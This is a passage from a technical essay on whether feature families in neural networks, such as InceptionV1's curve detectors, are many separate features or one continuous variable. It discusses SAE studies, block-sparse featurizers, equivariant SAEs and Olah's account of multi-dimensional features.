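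In the last kind of circuit, both the inputs and the outputs rotate. Olah and colleagues illustrate it with four early curve detectors, a quarter turn apart, that connect to four later ones. Each later detector receives excitation from the early detector with the same orientation and inhibition from the one with the opposite orientation. Both effects run along the tangent of the curve. From one later detector to the next, the source of the excitation changes and the spatial pattern of the weights turns by 90 degrees. Olah and colleagues express the symmetry as

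W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where W is the weight from unit a to unit b, and T replaces each unit with its rotated counterpart. The weight therefore depends only on the angle between the two units' orientations. With four detectors in each layer, the sixteen connections reduce to four cases. With ten evenly spaced detectors in each layer, a hundred connections would reduce to ten, which puts a number on the reader's saving.

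The same rule applies to transformations other than rotation. Units that detect a person beside an animal come in mirrored versions. Human detectors excite such a unit on the side where the person appears and inhibit it on the other. Dog detectors mostly do the reverse, and the sides are swapped in the mirrored unit. Detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads both feed into a unit that responds to either direction. A circuit can also treat two variables differently. Line detectors excited by colour contrasts of every hue across the line are also inhibited by contrasts at right angles to it, so their circuit is equivariant to rotation but invariant to hue.

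These regular weights are good evidence that the families are real, but weaker evidence that each family is many features. Suppose the weight between an early and a later curve detector were exactly the cosine of the angle between them, so +1 for the same orientation, 0 for a quarter turn and −1 for the opposite orientation. Because

cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b

the later layer would then need only two numbers from the early one, a cosine-weighted sum of its activations and a sine-weighted sum. Excitation from the same orientation and inhibition from the opposite one is therefore also what we would see if one layer passed a single angle to the next.

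Weights that change sharply between neighbours are harder to explain this way. In the hue circuit, for example, features excite those of the same hue, inhibit those of slightly different hues and have little effect on those of distant hues, a pattern that two numbers could not represent.

### Building a family by hand and by design

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues proposed that researchers could find meaningful algorithms in the connections between units. A demanding way to test such an algorithm is to build it, as Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did in *Curve Circuits*. They traced how InceptionV1 assembles curve detectors from simpler units for lines and edges, through several families in the early layers. They then built a small network on the same core ideas, setting its weights by hand instead of training it.

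The hand-made units responded to curves much like the natural ones. Training could have produced this resemblance even if the researchers hadn't understood the circuit, but they set the weights by hand, so it had to come from their account of the circuit.

The algorithm also explains some of the weaker responses of curve detectors. A unit that adds up short lines along an arc gets some input from a single straight edge, or from an angle whose sides lie near the arc. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) therefore treat these responses as a natural extension of curve detection and conclude that the units have no meaningful second function. The many-features view depends on this conclusion, since a unit with two unrelated functions would make a poor single feature.

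Still, the hand-made network uses separate curve units because its makers chose that design. It shows that separate units are enough to reproduce the behaviour, but *Curve Circuits* does not rule out that a design based on a cosine and a sine could reproduce it too.

Designers can build the copies into a network by forcing its weights to obey the equation above, as convolution does for shifts. Before convolutional networks, fully connected networks trained on images learned the same *Gabor filters* (small striped patches) at many different positions. Convolution made most of those copies unnecessary, but the first layer of a convolutional network still contains filters that differ mainly in rotation, scale and hue. In 2011, Bergstra, Courville and Bengio went further with a model that shifted, rotated and scaled a single Gabor filter.

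Olah and colleagues worried that researchers who group units by eye can fool themselves, so they tested their catalogue on the network described earlier, which was built with 16 rotated copies of half its features. If their families reflected real templates, a network with rotation built in should learn those same templates. There would be little reason to expect this if the families were only a convenient way to sort pictures of units. Many of the templates reappeared, and the team counted this as a successful prediction.

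The team imposed the rotated copies, so only the choice of templates counts as evidence. The team judged the resemblance by eye and reported only that many of the large families reappeared. The network's accuracy was also very poor, so it was not a working alternative to InceptionV1. The lack of tuning is a plausible reason, but a strict division into rotated copies and fully invariant units may also reduce accuracy somewhat.

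### Gorton's missing curve detectors

The weights of individual units cannot explain the gaps in the curve family. If the network divides orientation into parts, some of the parts seem to be missing. Gorton looked for them by training SAEs on InceptionV1's first five layers, with these settings:

| Layer | Sparsity penalty | Dictionary entries per unit |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 0.0000001 | 2 |
| conv2d1 | 0.000005 | 4 |
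| conv2d2 | 0.000005 | 4 |
| mixed3a | 0.0000035 | 8 |
| mixed3b | 0.0000035 | 8 |

The sparsity penalty, or L1 coefficient, sets how strongly training discourages a large total of feature activations. Gorton took activation vectors from ten positions in each image, favouring positions with large activations, since most of an image, such as the background, produces small ones. Each SAE trained on five billion vectors, many of them repeats.

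The layers mixed3a and mixed3b consist of parallel branches with different filter sizes. Gorton trained on only one branch of each to save computation. In mixed3b this was the branch with 5×5 filters, where the curve detectors are concentrated. That branch has 96 units, so the SAE had 768 dictionary entries.

Gorton then tested the resulting features with the same kind of drawn curves that the OpenAI team had used on the units. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others filled several of the gaps by responding most strongly to orientations that had no detector of their own. The family in mixed3b therefore has more members than researchers can find by examining single units.

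The SAEs also split units that seemed to have mixed functions. Researchers had been unable to classify unit 44 in conv2d1. The SAE decomposed it into brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrasts and more complex striped patterns. In mixed3b, unit 376 responds to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side. The SAE split it into a general boundary feature and one for fur, with the same orientation.

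In the curve family, the "double curve" unit 359 split mainly into three features, one for each of the two curves and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the SAE, and trained two more SAEs with higher sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell, while those of the two single-curve features grew.

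This fits Gorton's suspicion, but the penalty itself favours the same outcome. If a left-hand curve produces a consistent activation vector, one feature that points along it incurs a smaller penalty than two features that add up to it. A higher penalty also makes the SAE's reconstruction less accurate. The trend therefore supports reading unit 359 as two curve features in superposition, but it doesn't rule out that the network uses the double response for something.

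Gorton described the work as a very early report that gives examples instead of a systematic survey. Gorton later trained SAEs on all the branches of mixed3b together and added the results as an appendix. Curve features were among those most concentrated in the 5×5 branch, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight there. The SAEs trained on one branch could therefore capture only part of each feature, and may have missed other features entirely.

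The results support the many-features view by adding to the list of members that can be identified separately. But some members do not have a unit of their own, so the view can no longer rest on the fact that the network is made of units.

### The return to units in 2026

Results like these were one reason interpretability researchers moved from units to SAE features. Some researchers have since argued that units are worth studying again. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the units in the MLP layers of language models, the layers most like those described so far. They found that these units form as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used this result to trace causal circuits directly from unit to unit.

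Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the curve-detector studies and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a broader argument in October 2026. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *I Can See Everything*, argues that a network's own mechanisms are its natural building blocks and that people can understand them. Cammarata thinks that researchers, including himself, misread the main evidence for superposition.

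The central example is a unit in InceptionV1's layer mixed4e that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* presented it as mixing unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the unit also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. HeadTopics reported in *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the unit still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

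Cammarata calls the process behind such units *recursive generalisation*. A unit starts with one function and gains related ones during training. One unit in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The final set of triggers can look arbitrary to someone who doesn't know the steps between them. Under superposition, by contrast, the concepts in one unit need not be related.

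Cammarata also estimated how common clean units are. In 2023, a project he led at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 units in the language model GPT-2 XL. In a new random sample of 500 of the model's units, he found that about 70% had one main meaning, as Hindustan Times reported in *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. A preliminary audit of the newer and larger Qwen3-32B counted each unit's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

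A sample of 500 has a margin of error of only about four percentage points. There is more uncertainty about what counts as one meaning. The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models, methods and ways of counting, and Mowshowitz warned against reading them as a jump from one to the other.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made the same kind of objection to the essay as a whole. He found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK quoted him. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning unit too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Almost any set of images has something in common if the description is broad enough. The V-shape reading is better because it predicts responses to new images such as flames and fails for round ones, but not every label in a large audit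 will have been tested this way.

Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reported, that understanding each unit does not guarantee understanding the whole network, because units act in combination. A unit for pointed objects might play a different role when it fires together with one for socks. Curve families are a mild example, since one detector's response does not determine the orientation without its neighbours' responses. Labelling ten units correctly would still not explain how they jointly represent 30 degrees.

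Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* takes the more common view that units are polysemantic and each activation contributes to several features in ways that depend on context. Cammarata's figures do not rule this out, because a unit with one main function can also have minor ones.

Cammarata's most relevant example for feature families is a group of more than a hundred units in InceptionV1 that he calls "generalized pose neurons". Each one detects a particular pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share. Cammarata describes each as its own clean detector, which is the many-features view. But the direction an object faces is a continuous variable, like the orientation of a curve, so these detectors could be separate features or samples of a few variables. The essay's argument is mainly about whether units mix unrelated things. The members of a family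 are closely related, so a unit can pass that test on either reading.

Cammarata's approach would also change the number of features counted in the curve family. He recommends treating a unit with two or three meanings as one unit with a few grouped meanings. For unit 359, this would give one feature covering two related curves, where Gorton's SAEs mostly found two features.

### How many members does a family have?

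The main objection to the many-features view is that the number of features seems arbitrary, since a larger dictionary can always produce more of them. In the ten-detector code, for example, a curve at 18 degrees lies midway between two detectors and activates each at cos(2 × 18°) = 0.81. An SAE with one dictionary entry per detector must use both entries, with a total activation of 1.62. An additional entry pointing midway between the two can reconstruct the vector alone, with an activation of 0.81 × √2 = 1.14.

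Training penalises the total activation, which favours adding the extra entry and one in each of the nine other gaps. That makes twenty features from ten units, although the network has not changed. Further entries help less and less. One at 9 degrees, for instance, would reduce the total activation for a curve at that angle by only 0.08. But the calculation does not identify a correct number of entries.

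One reply is to count units instead of dictionary entries. InceptionV1 has about ten curve detectors in mixed3b, regardless of the tool used to study it. This reply works well for features that only interpolate between two neighbours, like the one at 18 degrees. It works less well for Gorton's results, because unit 359 contributes to two curve features despite lying outside the main family. One could separate the cases by checking whether each new feature draws only on its neighbours in the family or also on other units. Gorton varied the sparsity penalty but not the dictionary size, so the experiments don't show how many more curve features would have appeared with 2,000 entries.

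Another reply is that the number of features in a family can matter even if it is accidental. Compilers sometimes write out the body of a loop several times to make a program run faster. One compiler might make four copies and another eight. The algorithm doesn't specify the number, but someone who wants to edit the compiled program needs to know it. Similarly, another network might have twelve curve detectors in different positions, but the ten in InceptionV1 and the gaps between them determine which curves it detects poorly, and which it would detect poorly after losing one unit.

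A drawback of this reply is that the number of features is no longer a fact about curves or about vision in general. Two networks that do the same job could have different features throughout their early layers. A list of features that carries over from one network to another would have to consist of the templates and the variables over which they range.

Someone who reads a family as many features can make the counting rule more precise by counting separate sets of weights. Researchers already do this for position. They call a curve detector one unit, although a convolutional network applies it at thousands of places in an image. Olah and colleagues regard this weight sharing as one of their biggest advantages over neuroscientists, who face tens of thousands of shifted copies in an animal's brain. By the same rule, 16 rotated copies of a detector count as one feature when the network is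 built to make them share one set of weights. The ten curve detectors that a network learns without this constraint count as ten features, because each has its own weights.

However, the rule can give two different counts for the same behaviour. In the trained network with 16 forced rotations, writing out each rotated copy with its own weights raises the count from one feature to sixteen. Someone could then retrain or delete one copy without changing the other fifteen, which was impossible when they all shared one template. But until someone does, the network responds to every image exactly as before.

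## The case for reading a family as one continuous variable

On the one-variable view, InceptionV1 represents orientation, and each curve detector gives partial information about it. The number of detectors is like the number of marks on a ruler, which doesn't change the quantity being measured. The ten curve units in mixed3b and the larger set of curve features that Gorton found with SAEs both cover orientation.

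One reason to prefer this description is that it is more precise. In the worked example, the angle of 30 degrees could be determined only by combining the detectors' responses. Fel and colleagues point to a similar effect in human vision called *hyperacuity*, the ability to judge some quantities more finely than the spacing of the visual system's detectors.

*The World Inside Neural Networks*, from Goodfire, the company behind the block-sparse featurizer, describes geometric structures as the data structures of neural networks. Someone who didn't know how a laptop stores numbers could learn only so much about how it sorts them, and the researchers think the same applies to neural networks. Their example is a curve in a language model's activations that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". An SAE covers this curve with 23 features. An automatic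 labelling tool gave them labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and "Legal opinion party labels", none of which mentions rhyme. This may be partly because the features were labelled one at a time, since someone who saw all 23 together might have noticed the common sound.

People who hold this view still take the separate detectors seriously. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry* compares SAE features to the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant, and adds that a group of features can together reconstruct the whole manifold. Earlier, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues hypothesised that representations are fundamentally multi-dimensional, sorted an SAE's directions into clusters, and rebuilt the model's activations from one cluster at a time. Fel and colleagues wanted a tool that finds such groups during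 training.

### Activations as sums of points on manifolds

A tool of this kind needs a model of what activations are made of. Fel and colleagues take theirs from earlier work by Bhalla and co-authors:

x = Σ mᵢ, where the sum runs over the features i that are present and each mᵢ is a point on the manifold Mᵢ

If one position in an image contains a curve at 30 degrees and a patch of red, the activation vector there is the sum of one point on the orientation loop and one point on a hue loop. A network may have thousands of manifolds, but only a few contribute to any one vector.

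Explaining a vector therefore means finding which features are present and where each one lies on its manifold. Sparsity suits the first task, because most features are absent most of the time, but not the second. A curve that is present must have some orientation, and no orientation is simpler than another. But if the code is a cosine and a sine, an orientation of 0 degrees has one non-zero coordinate and an orientation of 45 degrees has two. A penalty that counts non-zero coordinates would be twice as large for the curve at 45 degrees.

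The cure is to count whole groups of coordinates. Rotating the two axes changes the coordinates but not the point they describe, so a fair penalty can depend only on the length of the group's vector, which is zero when the feature is absent and positive when it is present. In a BSF these groups are the blocks, and Fel and colleagues look for the code z that minimises

½‖x − zD‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

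where D contains the directions of all the blocks. The first term is the reconstruction error, and λ is the price of switching on a block.

They derive this formula from explicit assumptions. Each block is active with probability π, independently of the others. An active block's coordinates are equally likely to be anywhere inside a ball of radius R, and the activations include Gaussian noise with variance σ². The most probable code for a given x is then the one that minimises the formula, with

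λ = σ² log( (1 − π)/π × volume of the ball )

Activating a rare feature adds a larger penalty than activating a common one. If R is greater than 1 and blocks are small, the penalty also increases with the number of dimensions in the block, so a larger block has to reduce the error by more to be worth using.

The derivation needs one further assumption, that each manifold fits inside a low-dimensional flat subspace. This is stronger than assuming that each manifold has few variables. A circle, a helix and a loop with many harmonics each have one variable, but the circle needs two dimensions, the helix three, and the loop more still.

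*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) uses a similar model, a sparse sum of multi-dimensional features. Its SAEs tiled a toy circle with more and more directions, but did not tile manifolds this way when the distance from the centre also varied.

### How a block-sparse featurizer works

Finding the exact minimum takes an impractical amount of computation, so Fel and colleagues built three approximations. All three begin with an encoder that multiplies the activation vector by a matrix and produces b numbers for each block. With b = 2, three blocks might receive

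- (1.73, 1.00), with length 2.0
- (0.30, −0.40), with length 0.5
- (−0.72, 0.96), with length 1.2.

The simplest version, the Vanilla BSF, keeps the k blocks with the greatest length and sets the rest to zero. If k = 2, it keeps all the coordinates of the first and third blocks. A decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from these blocks, as in an SAE, and training reduces the squared error.

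An ordinary SAE would also apply a ReLU to each number. Here that would turn −0.72 into zero and move the third point to a different angle. Fel and colleagues left the ReLU out because it would limit a block of two coordinates to representing a quarter of a circle.

The Grassmannian BSF also keeps the k longest blocks, but requires the directions within each block to have length one and be at right angles. As a result, a block's coordinates have the same length as its contribution to the activation vector, and they don't distort the shape of the manifold. Training gradually breaks these constraints, so a standard matrix operation restores them every 20 steps. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, apart from one learned scale factor.

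The Group Lasso BSF has no fixed k. It subtracts a learned threshold from the length of each block and sets any block shorter than the threshold to zero. With a threshold of 0.6, the lengths in the example become 1.4, 0 and 0.6, and the two nonzero blocks keep their angles.

If the first block in the example represented curves, its length would give a strength of 2.0 and the position within it would give an orientation of 30 degrees. In larger blocks the learned axes are arbitrary, so Fel and colleagues use principal component analysis to find the directions along which the block's contributions vary most, then read the position along those directions.

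These readings have a counterpart in neuroscience, the *energy model* of the visual cortex, in which a cell adds the squared outputs of filters with the same orientation but different phases. If two outputs vary as a cosine and a sine, their squares add up to a constant, so the cell signals that an edge is present but not exactly where it is. A BSF keeps both the length of a block and the position within it, while such a cell keeps only the length.

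### The curve block in InceptionV1

*Structuring Sparsity*, which Cammarata co-wrote, returns to the curve family. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF with 16-dimensional blocks on InceptionV1, then showed the network drawings of curves at every orientation. Individual units and SAE features each responded to a narrow range of orientations, while one block stayed active through the full 360 degrees. That block's contributions formed a single connected loop.

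To see how the block encodes the angle θ, they split its contribution m(θ) into harmonics:

m(θ) = average + Σ (aₙ cos nθ + bₙ sin nθ)

The vectors aₙ and bₙ define a plane in which the nth harmonic goes round n times per turn of the curve. The table gives the percentage of variance in the first four harmonics.

| Response | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1's raw response to the curves | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
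| Curve block | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Control: first harmonic only | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Control: first harmonic plus noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The first three harmonics account for 89% of the block's variance. The first is the flat circle of the cosine-sine code. The second repeats every 180 degrees (cos 2(θ + 180°) = cos 2θ), so it records the curve's axis but not which way the curve faces. The third repeats every 120 degrees.

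Harmonics can describe any periodic response, including noise, so finding some variance in the second and third harmonics proves little. To control for this, Fel and colleagues report a test in an appendix. They kept the first harmonic of the network's response, replaced the rest (56% of the variance) with random noise of the same total size, and passed this artificial input through the same block. The noise spread thinly over hundreds of harmonics, and the real second and third harmonics were 470 and 314 times as large as those in the control. Without noise, the output contained only the first harmonic.

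This shows that the higher harmonics aren't noise and that the block doesn't create them. The block is active at every orientation, so its output is a linear function of its input, and a linear function can't add harmonics. But the control doesn't rule out separate detectors, because a ring of bell-shaped tuning curves also produces higher harmonics.

The raw response also shows that the block is an incomplete copy. The second harmonic has 59% as much variance as the first in the network, but only 31% as much in the block. Some of the structure that depends on orientation must therefore lie outside the block.

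Olah and colleagues had earlier observed that some families of detectors repeat after 180 degrees instead of 360. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, an account for general readers by Fel, Kowal and Byun, says that such units are simply reading off the second harmonic. The periods match, but that doesn't establish the claim, because nobody traced the weights between the block's second harmonic and those units. Line detectors, for instance, would repeat every 180 degrees even if they had nothing to do with a curve manifold. No family in Olah and colleagues' catalogue repeats every 120 degrees, so the third harmonic has no such counterpart.

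### Recovering manifolds that are known in advance

Nobody knows the true list of features in a trained network, so Fel and colleagues also tested BSFs on artificial data whose features were known. They placed 128 features in a 128-dimensional space. Half were single directions, and the rest were circles, discs, spheres, doughnut surfaces, Möbius strips, spirals and rolled-up sheets. Each activation vector was the sum of points from four randomly chosen features, without noise.

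For each feature, the researchers found the block whose activity best predicted when the feature was present, and measured how much of the variance in the feature's contribution that block could reproduce. The three BSFs scored between 0.93 and 0.97, where 1 would be perfect. A method given the true subspaces scored 0.99. A standard SAE scored about 0.53, even though the researchers gave it as many directions for each feature as the feature had dimensions.

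Two recent methods that also use multi-dimensional units did worse than the BSFs. SMixAE scored 0.71, which rose to 0.85 when Fel and colleagues removed its ReLU-like function and selected blocks by length. MFA, which assigns each activation vector to one region of the space, scored 0.38. It can't reproduce a vector that is the sum of a curve and a colour, because it selects one or the other. Adding up MFA's subspaces raised its score to 0.88.

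The improvements suggest that block sparsity matters more than the details of any one implementation. However, the researchers generated the data from the same additive model that BSFs assume. The test shows that a BSF can recover such manifolds when they exist, and that an SAE would probably break them up, but it doesn't show whether InceptionV1 contains them.

### Shorter descriptions of real activations

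To compare BSFs with SAEs on real networks without knowing the true features, Fel and colleagues used *minimum description length*, the principle that the best explanation of some data is the one that lets you transmit the data in the fewest bits. Reconstruction error was unsuitable because it always falls as blocks get bigger. The description length counts the bits needed to name the active blocks, send their coordinates and correct the remaining error, plus a share of the bits needed to send the dictionary.

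The clearest advantage of blocks is that specifying the active ones takes fewer bits. Specifying which 10 of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 78 bits (log₂ of the number of possible choices). If each block has three directions, an SAE with the same directions would have 3,000 entries, and specifying which 30 are active would take about 239 bits.

The comparison assumes that the SAE needs three entries for each block, but an SAE that tiles the manifold may need fewer. Naming 20 of 3,000 entries takes about 170 bits, and naming 10 takes about 94, only 16 more than naming the blocks. But using fewer entries means the SAE has larger errors or needs a larger dictionary, so the number of bits needed for naming isn't enough to decide between the SAE and the blocks.

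Fel and colleagues measured the full description length on DINOv3, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. To find out how much error was tolerable, they rounded the activations more and more coarsely. Image classification and segmentation (labelling each part of an image) hardly got worse until the error reached about 20% of the variance, but for depth estimation the limit was only about 10%. They then trained 288 featurizers, with blocks of 1 to 32 dimensions. At the 20% level, Grassmannian blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions for every dictionary size and sparsity they tried, and blocks of two to four dimensions did best.

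In these comparisons the SAE had as many entries as the BSF had blocks, and as many of them active, so both needed the same amount of information to name the active ones. The blocks did better because their smaller errors more than offset the extra coordinates and directions they needed. Blocks also did better overall in the other two BSFs, but the best block size for the Vanilla BSF ranged from one to three, so in some settings no larger block beat single directions. Fel and colleagues describe the minima as shallow and trust only the direction of the effect, not any exact block size.

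### How many dimensions a feature has

A block may use fewer than the 16 dimensions available to it. Fel and colleagues measured this with the *stable rank*, which is a block's total variance divided by the variance along its largest direction. The stable rank is 1 for a block that varies in only one direction and 16 for a block that varies equally in 16 directions. The average levelled off near 3 on DINOv3, and the researchers concluded that visual concepts typically have two to four dimensions.

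That figure depends on the measure. The same appendix gives the *effective rank*, which gives more weight to small directions. For Vanilla and Grassmannian BSFs with 16-dimensional blocks, it was 60 to 66% of the available dimensions, or about ten. A typical block therefore has two to four large directions and a long tail of smaller ones.

The number of dimensions does not determine the number of variables either. In the curve block, the first harmonic carries 59% of the variance. If the two directions of its plane share this equally, each carries 29.5%, and the stable rank by the usual definition is 100 / 29.5, or about 3.4. Yet the loop has only one variable, orientation, and its first three harmonics alone occupy six dimensions. An average of three dimensions per block is therefore consistent with features that have one, two or three variables each.

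### Lighting, shadow and other blocks in DINOv3

The lighting experiment comes closest to a curve family in a modern network, because the researchers controlled the variable. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve three-dimensional objects, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, while moving an artificial sun around and above them. They then searched a BSF for blocks whose contributions varied with the lighting in the same way for every object. One block tracked how much sunlight reached the object, another tracked the amount of cast shadow, and both were active for all twelve objects.

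These blocks seem to represent lighting independently of the object, but they are weaker evidence about the internal geometry of blocks. The block's length followed the true brightness at every height of the sun, but length is a single number, like the strength of an SAE feature. Fel and colleagues also report that position within the block orders the degree of illumination, and say that an SAE would have split lighting into many directions. They illustrate the blocks' behaviour in detail but don't show the corresponding SAE features.

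Other blocks have less tidy variables. In one, the position runs from the foot of an arch to its top, and in another from the wrist to the fingertips of a hand holding something. Both look like continuous variables. A third block runs from leafy cabbage to cauliflower florets, which could equally be two related features that share a block because they often look alike.

Blocks also detected ImageNet classes better than single SAE features did, and gave smoother maps of where in an image a concept was active. With 64 active blocks, the maps were about five times smoother for four-dimensional blocks than for single directions. Blocks have some of this advantage by construction, because the class detectors could choose the best direction within each block, while an SAE feature has only one. The length of a block also stays high as an arch bends from one orientation to the next, whereas an SAE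 that tiles the arch switches from feature to feature.

### One feature and a rule for turning it

Other researchers have tried to describe a whole family at once by using the transformation that connects its members. A *crosscoder* is a variant of the SAE whose dictionary entries span several sets of activations, such as those of different layers. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) instead uses one set for each of 16 rotations of an image and their 16 mirror images. Each entry contains the activations that a feature produces for all 32 versions, which the crosscoder has to predict from the original image alone.

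This makes it easy to recognise members of the same family. Rotating the image only moves the 32 parts of an entry to new places, so Gorton compared two entries by trying every rotation and reflection and keeping the best match. On mixed3b, this method sorted the features into groups that largely matched the families people had found by eye, and it separated them more clearly than an ordinary SAE did. One group, which Gorton labelled "divots and corners", formed a spectrum from angular to curved shapes.

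The entries also show a feature's symmetry without hand-drawn stimuli. The parts of a curve entry matched again only after 360 degrees, and those of a line entry after 180. Gorton mentions separate evidence, in a 2024 social media post, that the curve features found by SAEs form a manifold.

A group crosscoder still has separate entries for curves at different orientations, each with its own record of what happens when the image turns. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, used one set of features for all orientations by training an SAE to give the same features for an image and its rotated versions. They separately learned a matrix M that converts the activations for an upright image into those for the same image after a quarter turn. Applying M twice gives a half turn. The number of parameters stays the same however many rotations there are, whereas the entries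 of a group crosscoder grow with each added rotation.

In a small convolutional network trained on drawn shapes, a single matrix explained 99% of the variance in the activations for rotated images, compared with 18% if one assumed that rotation changed nothing. For a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, the figures were 98% and 95%, so there was much less change to explain. Classifiers generally did better with the equivariant SAE's output than with the output of ordinary SAEs, often even though the equivariant SAE's reconstruction was worse.

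This is good evidence that a feature plus a rotation rule can be a more useful description than a list of rotated copies, but it doesn't show that the network has a continuous variable. Reordering a family of separate detectors is also a linear map, and Erdogan and Lucic tested only quarter turns and flips, leaving continuous rotations to future work. They also give their SAE the rotation angle as an input rather than having it read the orientation from the activations, whereas the position within a BSF block is supposed to provide the angle.

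### How much of the result does the method assume?

Fel and colleagues call their model a hypothesis about activations, describe every featurizer as a guess about how a network's representations arise, and suspect that blocks would suit language and video poorly. A BSF always returns blocks, just as an SAE always returns directions. It is still a real finding that one block covered the full circle of curves in InceptionV1, because the BSF could have failed, for example by spreading the curves over several blocks that each covered part of the circle.

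The size of that block makes the finding less decisive. The ten curve units are ten directions in activation space, so a 16-dimensional block has room for each on its own axis. Such a block would stay active through a full turn even if the network represented the ten detectors as separate features. Training would also tend to produce such a block, because each orientation activates two or three neighbouring detectors, and a BSF needs fewer of its k active blocks when directions that are active together share a block. These overlaps between neighbours could bring the whole ring into one block.

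A much smaller block couldn't hold the whole family. If each harmonic divides its variance equally between two directions, the best three directions of the curve block cover the first harmonic and half of the second, which is about 68% of the block's variance. The rest would have to go to other blocks or remain as error. Blocks of about three dimensions gave the shortest descriptions of DINOv3. Fel and colleagues varied the block size on that network but reported the curve family only at 16 dimensions. The one-variable view therefore has its own counting problem, because the number of blocks may depend on how many dimensions the researcher allows in each, just as the number of SAE features in a family grows with the dictionary.

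Two curves at the same position would be a harder test. The additive model gives each manifold one point at a time, just as a variable has one value at a time. If curves at 30 and 210 degrees added their contributions, the odd harmonics would cancel and the even ones would double. The sum would still lie within the block's 16 dimensions but not on the loop, so no single orientation would describe it. The published sweep varied the orientation of one curve at a time, so it doesn't show how the block responds to two orientations at once.

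## The case that both readings describe the same code

When there is only one curve at a position, the two readings are interchangeable, because the responses of the ten detectors determine the curve's orientation and strength, and vice versa. On the third view, the central fact about a feature family is that "ten detectors" and "one variable" describe the same activation vectors. To be more than a compromise, the view needs an explanation of why a list of detectors and a smooth loop carry the same information, and when they don't.

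### A manifold made of rays

Olah set out the argument in Anthropic's notes of July 2024. *Toy Models of Superposition*, which he co-wrote, had required the features of a linear representation to be one-dimensional as well as to add and scale like vectors. He now dropped the first requirement, so a representation is linear if it meets two conditions:

- *Composition as addition*: if several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their separate vectors.
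- *Intensity as scaling*: if a feature is stronger, its vector is longer but points the same way.

Olah considers this arithmetic more fundamental than whether each feature has only one dimension. If some features have several dimensions, most interpretability methods need only small changes, but if features don't add, researchers would have to rethink even what a network's weights mean.

The conditions restrict the shape of a feature manifold. Features can add without confusion if the manifold is at right angles to other features, or nearly so under superposition. The scaling condition is stricter, because a change in strength may change only the vector's length, leaving its direction to carry the meaning. The single-number code in the worked example therefore fails it, while the cosine-sine pair and the ten detectors meet it.

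Scaling the point for 30 degrees up from zero traces a *ray*, and every point on that ray means "curve at 30 degrees" at some strength. This ray is a one-dimensional feature. The points for 30.5 and 31 degrees have their own rays, so Olah describes the whole manifold as something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features. Methods that search for single directions work on multi-dimensional features for the same reason, because a researcher who looks only for curves at 30 degrees will find a direction for them.

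### Two tests for choosing a description

Olah suggested two considerations for choosing between the descriptions if every multi-dimensional feature is also a collection of one-dimensional ones. The first is whether the network represents intermediate values. If a language model represents "midnight on Tuesday" as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence that the days lie on a continuum rather than being seven features that happen to occur in similar contexts. The second is whether some set of directions is *privileged*, meaning that it divides up the manifold in an especially natural way. If no direction is privileged, any finite list of features is an arbitrary selection from an infinite set.

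Any group of features can be redescribed in other coordinates, so the third view would be trivial without the first test. S-curve detectors and their mirror images fail this test because no rotation in the plane gives meaning to the points on the line between their two activation vectors. Curve detectors pass because a curve at 18 degrees has its own activation vector between those for 0 and 36 degrees.

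The second test is harder to apply. The units of InceptionV1 look privileged because the ReLU acts on each one separately, but no unit's axis is one of the rays. In the ten-detector code, every curve activates more than one detector. A curve at exactly 36 degrees, for example, gives 1.00 at its own detector and 0.31 at each neighbour, so its ray is about 24 degrees from that detector's axis in activation space. The many-features reading counts the axes, while Olah's argument is about the rays.

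Olah said he was not at all confident that these definitions would last. According to the notes, judging a manifold by its largest directions can also be misleading. A network may need to distinguish nearby values more sharply than a plain circle allows, and the small directions that look like noise may provide that extra separation.

### Counting characters in a line of text

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest worked example of a code that fits both descriptions. It examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. The model must keep track of how many characters have appeared since the last break, but its input doesn't include that count and represents each word or word fragment only as an arbitrary ID number.

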